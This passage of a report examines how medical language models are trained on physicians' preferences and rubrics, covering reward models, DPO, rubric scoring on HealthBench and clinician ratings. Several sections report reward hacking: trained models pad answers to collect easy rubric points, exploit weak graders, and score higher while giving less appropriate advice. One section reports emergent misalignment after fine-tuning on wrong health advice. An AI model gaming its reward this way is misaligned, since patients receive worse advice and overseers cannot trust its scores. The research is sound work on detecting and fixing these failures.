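r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

and its terms have the following meanings.

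- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula based on the cues.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the best linear formula for reproducing them. That formula is the model of the expert.
- G is the match between the two formulas, the correlation between their predictions.
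- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave over, meaning the part of the outcomes that the first one misses and the part of the judgements that the second one misses.

Suppose a doctor estimates how likely patients with chest pain are to have a heart attack, and that Re is 0.70, Rs is 0.75, G is 0.60 and C is 0. The doctor's accuracy is G × Re × Rs, or 0.315. A model of the doctor applies the same policy with perfect consistency, so Rs becomes 1 and accuracy rises to 0.42. A rule fitted to outcomes has an accuracy of Re, or 0.70.

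The model leads by 0.105, and the two square roots in the equation multiply to about 0.47, so the doctor does better than the model only if C is greater than 0.105 / 0.47, or about 0.22. C measures what the doctor gets right that a weighted sum of the recorded cues cannot express. This might be a fact that nobody recorded, such as how grey the patient looks or the broken leg in Meehl's example, or it might be a real interaction, such as a symptom that matters only in older patients.

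Goldberg's psychologists had an average G of 0.68, Re of 0.46 and Rs of 0.77. With those values, they would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match their models, but their average was 0.08. They had some insight that a linear formula could not capture, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than this insight raised it.

### How much experts lose to their models

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, later pooled these quantities from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the models of their judgements would have scored 0.64. The models' advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts had an average C of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for novices, so they probably knew more that the models missed. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, however, and about four in five came from laboratories.

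The evidence from medicine is weaker than Goldberg's result suggests. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered 52 tasks, in which models of the judges were more accurate than the judges themselves by 0.07 on average. In the 14 medical tasks, the average advantage was 0.00. Results varied between studies. Models of nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease more accurately than the physicians did, by 0.07. But when 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, they were more accurate than their models by 0.05, with a guideline expert's view as the standard.

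Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected the results for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, which raised the models' advantage over physicians from 0.01 to 0.35 on the same ten medical tasks. The corrected figure may be a fair estimate of the advantage under perfect measurement, but hospitals have to work with imperfect measurements. The uncorrected results give no reason to expect a linear model of physicians to be more accurate, on average, than the physicians themselves.

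Their list also includes a study in which pathologists rated Hodgkin's biopsies from 193 patients. Models of the overall ratings were no better than the ratings themselves. The equation predicts this result when G is close to zero, because the expert's policy then has little to do with the outcome, and applying it consistently does not help.

### From formulas to reward models

A modern reward model is far more flexible than Goldberg's regressions. It takes a whole conversation as input and can learn that a symptom matters only in combination with another, so it can capture some of what C stands for. It cannot capture a physician's reasons that depend on information outside the text. With too few training labels, it is also more likely than a regression with 11 weights to fit the noise in them.

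The limit set by G still applies. Suppose a developer trains a linear reward model on the invented doctor's judgements. More of the same doctor's ratings would bring the model's accuracy closer to 0.42, but no number of them would raise it to 0.70, because they don't contain the missing information about what happens to patients. The developer might not notice, because reward models are usually tested on how well they predict physicians' choices, and a model could score perfectly on that test whatever the value of G.

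Supervised fine-tuning on experts' answers can also remove noise. The 2024 paper *Transcendence* is named after the effect it describes, in which a model outperforms the experts who produced its training data. The paper's simplest case is a single expert who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. Suppose a doctor choosing among four options picks at random 40% of the time and otherwise gives the right answer. The doctor then gives the right answer 70% of the time and each wrong answer 10% of the time. A language model trained on enough of these answers learns roughly the same percentages. Developers can then lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, until it always gives the most probable answer, which here is the right one.

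The same procedure makes a habitual mistake worse. If the doctor orders the wrong test for 70% of patients with diabetes, the model learns that the wrong test is the most probable answer, and at a low temperature it recommends that test for all of them.

The Hodgkin's study suggests another way to use experts: ask them what to look for, then combine their judgements with a formula. A rubric does something similar. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The study also trained a small language model on more than 52,000 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. This is also a model of the expert, but it predicts narrow judgements instead of an overall verdict. One of the study's scores is the share of criteria that an answer meets, which gives every criterion equal weight,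 as in Dawes's method.

Dawes's results make equal weights a reasonable default, but those results concern average accuracy over many cases. An answer that meets 29 criteria but overlooks a drug allergy could kill someone. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that unweighted criteria do not reflect how serious different errors are, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

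Physicians also answered 285 of the cases themselves. A separate group of physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average, perhaps partly because busy doctors write briefly. A model trained to copy physicians' answers would therefore behave quite differently from one trained to satisfy physicians' criteria, although both targets are forms of expert preference.

### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

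Developers often collect judgements from several physicians and use the average or the majority vote. To see what this achieves, split each physician's error on a case into a part that all physicians share and a part that is that physician's own. Let the shared part have variance τ² across cases and the individual part have variance σ². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so larger errors count for more. If the individual parts are independent of each other, the error in the average of n physicians has variance

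τ² + σ²/n

Adding physicians shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. Suppose physicians estimate risk in percentage points, with τ² equal to 4 and σ² equal to 12. The variance is 16 for one physician, 8 for three, 5 for twelve and 4.12 for a hundred. The first two extra physicians halve the variance, and the last 88 reduce it by only 0.88. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant error, such as every physician overestimating every risk by two points, and the variance doesn't include that error.

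*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the same condition for language models. A model trained on many noisy experts can outperform them by giving the most common answer, as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. Physicians' errors are often correlated, because they had similar training and face similar risks. If fear of a lawsuit makes most emergency doctors order too many tests for chest pain, the most common answer will also be too many tests, and adding more of these doctors to the training data won't correct it.

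Goldberg's data show both effects. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. This was a bigger improvement than modelling had produced. A formula fitted to the average ratings did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Averaging raised consistency from 0.77 to 0.89 but G only from 0.68 to 0.72, and the group's correlation with the diagnoses remained well short of the best formula's 0.46. The psychologists seem to have shared some wrong ideas about which scores mattered. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a formula that simulates them will weight it wrongly too.

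Disagreement among experts can be useful to a developer who has outcome data. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) modeled the screening of job applicants and found that an algorithm trained on past human decisions can remove the humans' bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. Inconsistent screeners sometimes let through a candidate they would normally reject, which creates an accidental experiment. If the screeners are perfectly consistent, this never happens, and the algorithm copies their bias or makes it worse.

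### Why physicians disagree about AI answers

Averaging physicians' judgements can remove only the part of their disagreement that is noise. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an AI's answer met a given criterion. Nearly every case, meaning one answer paired with one criterion, had exactly two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Choosing the better of two answers may be harder. The split votes in *ClinAlign* imply that any two of its three physicians disagreed about 30% of the time.

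Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variance of the yes-or-no labels. Differences in how strict physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a developer would gain almost nothing by excluding harsh or lenient raters.

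The 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as noise, although the paper largely treats it as noise. Some answers met their criterion and others did not, and the statistical model had no term for the individual case to capture this. A rough calculation separates the two parts. For yes-or-no labels, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement about the same case makes up roughly 60% of the total. A little over 20% of the total reflects differences between answers that the analysis left unexplained.

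Even the 60% may not all be random, because a physician may have a stable, well-founded view of a case that a colleague does not share. To test this, researchers would have to show each physician the same case twice, and nobody did so for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians rating AI answers are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement is noise.

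The clearest pattern involved missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled many of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty in them.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement among physicians by about two and a half, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. This is probably because physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should reflect this. When someone asks about chest pain without giving their age, however, each physician has to imagine a patient. One may picture a healthy 25-year-old and accept an answer that suggests rest, while another pictures a 70-year-old with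 diabetes and rejects it.

The study did not test this explanation directly, but another of its results is consistent with it. Among seven groups of cases, physicians disagreed most about those on seeking context (30.0%) and least about those on hedging, or how an answer should express uncertainty (19.2%). But the type of uncertainty accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

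This kind of disagreement calls for a different remedy from ordinary noise. When a question leaves out details about the patient, a majority vote reflects the raters' most common assumption about those details, and a reward model trained on such votes would learn to make the same assumption. Developers can address the cause by adding the patient's age and medical history before asking for ratings, or by rewarding the AI for asking about them. Neither step would reveal errors that physicians share, because two physicians with the same misconception would agree, and their case would be counted among the 77.5% without a split.

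## How are models trained on physicians' preferences, and how does that fail?

Developers turn physicians' judgements into a training score in two main ways. They can ask physicians which of two answers is better, or they can have physicians write or edit a rubric, which is a checklist of weighted criteria that another model uses to grade answers.

### Learning from pairs

Statisticians call the reward model's formula, in which σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into a probability, the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranged, it gives the gap that matches a probability p that physicians prefer answer w to answer l:

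r_w − r_l = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The gap should be 0.69 if two of three physicians prefer the first answer, and 2.2 if nine in ten do.

The developer fits a reward model by adjusting its scores to minimize the average penalty, −ln σ(r_w − r_l), over all recorded choices. If the records include all three votes on a split pair, the average penalty for that pair is lowest when the majority's choice scores 0.69 higher than the other response. If they include only the majority vote, the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap grows, as it would for a unanimous pair, so the training data doesn't show that the choice was close.

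The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, which reflects which answer is better but not whether either is safe. If both answers tell a man having a heart attack to rest at home, physicians still have to pick one, perhaps the kinder one, and training makes that answer more probable.

The shortcut that lets direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the reward model starts from the usual goal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to raise the reward while paying a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

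π(y | q) ∝ π_ref(y | q) · exp( r(q, y) / β )

Here π(y | q) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to question q, and π_ref is the same probability under the original model. Solving for r gives β · ln(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when the formula compares two answers to the same question, so the developer can put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* gives the resulting penalty, which for a text-only model is

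−ln σ( β · ln[π(y_w | q) / π_ref(y_w | q)] − β · ln[π(y_l | q) / π_ref(y_l | q)] )

For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The gap is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that physicians choose the preferred answer. Because they did choose it, training keeps widening the gap. With a larger β, smaller changes to the model produce the same gap.

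### What training on pairs does well

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*. They fine-tuned two small models on several medical tasks, then applied DPO to the best fine-tuned version. The table shows the results for one of the models, Llama3 8B. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

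| Task | Original model | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising urinary tract infections (F1) | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Open-ended medical exam questions (correct) | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Summarising hospital notes (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message (F1) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Judging whether a message is urgent (F1) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

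Fine-tuning was enough for the infection task, which had a strict written definition. DPO helped on the other tasks, where the rule is harder to state. The second model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern except on urgency, where DPO made no significant difference. Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO helps because the model is trained on bad answers as well as good ones. DPO needed two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning.

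These results provide only limited evidence about training on physicians' preferences, because only the message tasks depended on a physician's judgement, and one physician labelled all the messages. For the exam questions, the preferred answer was the official one and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random, so the model was trained to answer correctly. For the summaries, GPT-4 wrote the preferred versions and a small model, Llama 2 7B, wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also graded the results, so part of that gain may come from matching GPT-4's style more closely.

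Preference pairs also work well for removing a specific fault. Models that write radiology reports sometimes refer to earlier scans that never took place. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a team that used DPO, with pairs curated by GPT-4, to suppress these references without making the reports less accurate.

### Learning from rubrics

With a rubric, the grading model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the decisions into a reward. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

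R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, and each w is the criterion's weight. Criteria that describe bad behaviour have negative weights. Developers usually limit the result to between 0 and 1, then train the model with a method such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

Much of the research on medical rubrics uses HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the 262 physicians who helped build it have practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations fall into seven themes, such as emergencies and the handling of uncertainty, and some came from people deliberately trying to make a model fail. A grading model checks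 the response against each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that some newer evaluations penalise longer answers, including HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark based on real chats with clinicians.

*ClinAlign* is an example of training with physicians' rubrics. After physicians had voted on the 7,034 pairs of answers, Lyu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric from each pair and its majority vote. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them, with further rounds until both agreed. About three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The project took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours, or about five minutes and $2 per question.

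Lyu and colleagues also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as giving ordered next steps when an emergency is possible. GPT-5.1 could then use these principles to write rubrics for new questions without further work by physicians. The table shows how a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored after training on each kind of rubric. HealthBench Hard is a subset of difficult conversations, and the reasoning questions come from a different benchmark.

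| Training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 |
| Rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Rubrics edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 |
| Rubrics written from the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 |

A larger, 30-billion-parameter model improved from 15.0 to 33.4 on HealthBench Hard, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 31.6. The physicians' edits added 4.1 points on the full benchmark but only 1.7 on the hard subset, where the drafts had already produced most of the gain. On questions about safety and ethics, the unedited drafts scored higher than the edited ones, at 85.3 against 81.7. However, physicians also influenced the unedited drafts, because GPT-5.1 was given information about which answer they had preferred.

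Reasoning improved much less than scores on HealthBench Hard. Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method mainly makes answers more helpful and safer, and does little to improve the model's reasoning. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics may do well on it partly by learning to satisfy rubrics.

### How a sum can reward the wrong answer

Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for an hour. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance. It gives 2 points for each of ten easier items, such as explaining what can cause chest pain, advising him to stop smoking and suggesting questions for his doctor. The maximum is 30.

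One answer never mentions an ambulance but includes all ten easy items, so it scores 20 out of 30. Another tells the man to call an ambulance and includes two easy items, so it scores 14. The first answer gets the higher reward, even though he could die if he relies on it and the second could save his life. If GRPO compares these two answers, their average score is 17, so training makes the first more probable and the second less probable.

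Giving the ambulance item more weight is only a partial fix. If that item were worth 17 points, the second answer would win by 21 to 20. But if the rubric's writer then added one more easy item, the first answer could score 22 and win again.

An answer that included everything would score 30, so the sum never directly rewards leaving out the advice to call an ambulance. But some points are much easier to earn than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that a model can add general advice with almost no difficulty, whereas recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that it does not reliably have. Training that raises the average reward will therefore tend to teach the model to earn the easy points first.

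### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests whether this happens in practice. The team trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum on medical questions, using rubrics from a large, automatically generated dataset, and then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage, which most studies report, is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the team kept out of training. It measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the person, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly.

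Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a parent wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both clinicians' criteria. One criterion was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care in a long text.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures. On HealthBench's test of graders, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It is therefore a reasonable substitute, although it did clearly worse than physicians on complex responses. Two models that judged the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where they had a clear preference.

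The team could see the incentive before any training. They made small edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward.

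### Is the grader to blame?

A model may also score well because the grader makes mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training a model with one grader and checking that grader's decisions with three stronger ones. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three stronger graders marked as unmet.

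With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. In just over a third of all the mistaken credits, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In most of the others, the grader credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the stronger graders on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong grader agreed with them on 92%. This modest difference in accuracy made the weak grader much easier for the model to exploit.

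The problem remained even with the strong grader. The three stronger models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues think missing penalties are the likely cause of the worse answers. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric's author can hardly list every way an answer might mislead, whereas listing what a good answer should mention is feasible. Language models made all these judgements, and the link between the rubrics' content and the worse answers is a correlation.

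### What fixes it, and by how much

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the problem to how the formula combines the criteria. To test this, the team repeated the training with one change at a time. Each result below for a trained model is an average of three runs.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
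| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for changing the model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference, so length alone does not explain the loss. Giving critical criteria more weight did not help either. Coverage rose only slightly under the strong penalty, which shows that the penalty kept appropriateness high mostly by preventing the model from learning. A grader from another company ranked the trained models in nearly the same order.

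Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. A group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it. The full remedy, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It recovered 10.8 points, or 38%.

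Grouping helps with the chest pain rubric, but not enough. If the ambulance is grouped with two related items, such as not driving himself to hospital, and the other eight easy items are split into two groups of four, an answer that leaves out the ambulance loses 14 points instead of 10. Its score drops from 20 to 16, while the other answer still scores 14 if its two easy items are the related ones. The lead shrinks from six points to two, but it remains because the group scores are still added together. ProRubric's answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

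The regrouping may be unnecessary, because asking the grader to read the whole rubric and give one overall grade worked equally well in medicine and needed no rewriting. The two explanations are compatible, since changing only how the criteria combine recovered over a third of the loss, and missing penalties could account for part of the rest.

A much simpler method gave the best medical result. The team fine-tuned the same model on answers from the dataset that had supplied the rubrics, using only answers that had scored highest of six attempts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and the model did about as well as ProRubric on HealthBench. Lyu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning gave no lasting improvement on new questions, but they used 9,000 examples, compared with about 26,000 here. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark,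 where ProRubric lost almost nothing. Rubrics may therefore be safer for choosing good examples than as a score for the model to maximise.

Some errors are serious enough to justify a veto. *ProMedical* counts safety violations separately and, for each one, subtracts a penalty larger than all the points an answer can earn. If leaving out the ambulance were a violation, the answer with ten easy items would always lose. On the project's own benchmark, training with this reward improved safety compliance by 21.7%. However, the veto covers only dangers that someone has listed, and applying it by mistake gives a good answer a bad score.

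Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. Some graders give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a grader may separate good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on one criterion than on another. If the margin is 20 for "mentions drinking fluids" and 5 for "judges the urgency correctly", the first has four times the influence. Rescaling every criterion to the same margin would correct this imbalance, but in the paper's tests, which were not medical, it usually made the rankings worse, partly because it magnified the grader's errors on the criteria that were hardest to grade.

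### Learning style instead of correctness

DPO can reward the wrong feature of an answer, even though it has no rubric for a model to exploit. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so any word can contribute to the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. In a 60-word radiology report where only the word "left" matters, making every word 5% more probable widens the gap as much as making "left" alone about 19 times more probable.

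This matters most when the two answers differ in style, for example when the preferred answer is a short, structured reference and the rejected one is the model's own longer answer. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* found that the models which copied the length of their reference answers also got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so a developer who checked only that measure would think training was going well.

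The team also compared three trained models on the same correct X-ray reports to see which had raised the probability of the medical words most. The DPO model came first on 14% of the reports, compared with the 33% expected by chance. It came first most often on the non-medical words.

Their remedy is to build pairs of answers that differ only in the incorrect words. If the model places a shadow in the right lung when it is in the left, the preferred answer changes only "right" to "left", and only the changed words count towards the reward. The team also trained on copies of the images with the relevant area hidden and the preference reversed, so that the model would not learn to give the correct answer without seeing the evidence. The full method raised average scores over DPO by 5.3 points on one model and 4.7 on another. It requires someone to know exactly which words are wrong, which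 is easier when describing the side of a lesion than when discussing whether to have surgery.

Savage and colleagues probably avoided much of this problem on the exam questions, because the right and wrong options came from the same exam and looked alike.

### When physicians can no longer improve the answers

Both methods assume that physicians can tell a better answer from a worse one. When OpenAI released HealthBench, it said that models "already outperform experts in writing responses" to the benchmark's examples, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Models may lead partly because their answers are more complete, which rubrics reward. But if a model's answers really are better than physicians' answers, training it to imitate physicians will make it worse.

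Comparisons can remain useful for longer than physician-written answers, because people can often recognise a better answer that they could not have written. But as the differences between answers get harder to see, each comparison needs more physicians. If each physician independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of nine will be right about 95% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 270 physicians per pair of answers.

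Preferences for things like a confident tone do not fade in the same way. Suppose physicians choose the medically better answer 55% of the time and the more confident one 65% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would learn the preference for confidence more easily, and more votes would only make that preference clearer.

Rubrics can delay this point, because a physician who could not write a better answer may still notice that a checklist lacks a question about pregnancy. In *ClinAlign*, physicians' edits to the rubrics improved the HealthBench score even though GPT-5.1 had written the drafts. But even a physician who reads carefully cannot tell which of two plausible treatments will work better if nobody has compared them in patients.

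### Training on wrong medical advice

Physicians may reward errors they cannot detect, and some experiments suggest that training a model on bad medical advice can also change its behaviour outside medicine. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately wrong answers to health questions, and it began to give malicious or unethical answers to questions on other subjects. A mild effect appeared even when only 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, and reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers could also cause the problem. These experiments are only weak evidence about ordinary expert error, because a model wrote the wrong answers on instruction, whereas physicians' mistakes are mostly honest and scattered among good advice. When Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary text written by people, they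 saw broad misbehaviour only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a negligible effect in two small models trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary conversation. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early, but with reckless medical advice the misbehaviour appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task. The more immediate risk from physicians' errors is that the model will repeat them to patients.

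## Do physicians' ratings track patient outcomes?

If physicians usually prefer the advice that does patients the most good, training on their preferences should improve patients' health even when nobody measures outcomes. Only a few studies have compared ratings with patients' later outcomes. More have compared one kind of rating with another, and the conflicts they found give some reason to doubt that physicians' preferences track outcomes, because conflicting ratings cannot all be good guides to them.

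### Preferred answers and harmful answers

MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation) is a platform where clinicians judge language models' answers to medical questions. A clinician sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. The clinician also scores both answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score means the answer is misleading or unsafe.

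*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues) analysed 18,685 of these comparisons, in which 736 clinicians judged 13 models. It found that models clinicians often preferred could still have substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers. The longer *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to 26,804 comparisons. The table shows the share of negative ratings on each criterion for six of the models.

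| Model | Preference score | Negative for harmlessness | Negative for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The preference scores come from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the gap of 1.35 between GPT-OSS and Llama means clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Llama about 79% of the time. Yet they rated GPT-OSS's answers as harmful more than twice as often as Llama's. (Llama's perfect record on accuracy probably rests on few ratings, since its average score has a very wide margin of error.) Across the 12 models with published results, the correlation between preference score and the rate of harmful answers is about −0.06, or practically zero. A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which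 would mean preferred models tended to be safer, but the data in the paper's table do not yield that figure.

These comparisons between models are weak evidence because the models did not all answer the same questions. For example, only models that can read images had to interpret ECGs, and they did very badly at it. Comparing pairs of answers to the same question is fairer. In about 5,200 such comparisons with complete ratings, clinicians chose the answer they had scored as safer 54% of the time and the less safe one 4% of the time. In the other 42%, they had scored both answers equally for harmlessness.

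So when clinicians saw a difference in safety, they preferred the safer answer in about 93% of cases, which is much better than the paper's title suggests. That figure may be too high, because the same person chose the answer and gave the scores, and people may score an answer generously once they have decided they like it. A reward model trained on these choices would also learn from the 42% of pairs where something other than harmlessness determined the choice.

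Elhassan and colleagues measured how well different features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Harmlessness and accuracy together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. All the features combined reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily and we cannot tell from these data which of them drove the choices. Completeness is also partly a matter of safety, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is dangerous. The preference for length is more worrying. Preferred answers tended to be longer, yet clinicians rated long answers as harmful about twice as often as short ones, although difficult questions may produce answers that are both long and wrong.

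The team also recalculated the ranking after reversing every vote for an answer that the clinician had scored lower than the alternative on harmlessness or accuracy, and some models changed position. A developer could clean preference pairs this way before training, but in the comparisons with complete ratings it would reverse at most about 6% of the votes and leave ties unchanged.

A developer could instead train directly on clinicians' safety ratings, but these are noisy too. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.31 for agreement among clinicians on MOOVE about which of two answers was safer, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A safety rating is also still a clinician's opinion of a text, with no patient involved.

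### A better match that physicians liked less

Physicians' ratings sometimes conflict with the decisions other physicians made in practice. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. For each patient, the model had to identify the type of infertility, give a diagnosis, and choose a treatment method (such as IVF), a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries, and a starting dose.

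The team first fine-tuned the model on the hospital's recorded plans, together with explanations that another language model had written in the style of two specialists. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The reward depended only on how closely the final decisions matched the recorded ones, with full credit for a dose within 25 units. Physicians compared both models' answers with the original plan for 100 patients, without knowing which was which.

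| | Fine-tuned model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with recorded decisions | 76.69% | 77.14% |
| Answers with invented or irrelevant content | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Physicians' rating of the reasoning (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Physicians' rating of feasibility (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Physicians chose it as the best of three | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The first row, which Liu and colleagues call "accuracy", measures agreement with what one hospital did between 2020 and 2022. They did not look at how many patients became pregnant. GRPO added only four or five matches per 1,000 decisions, and agreement on the drug regimen fell. Several regimens may suit the same patient, so a reward for matching the recorded one penalises reasonable alternatives.

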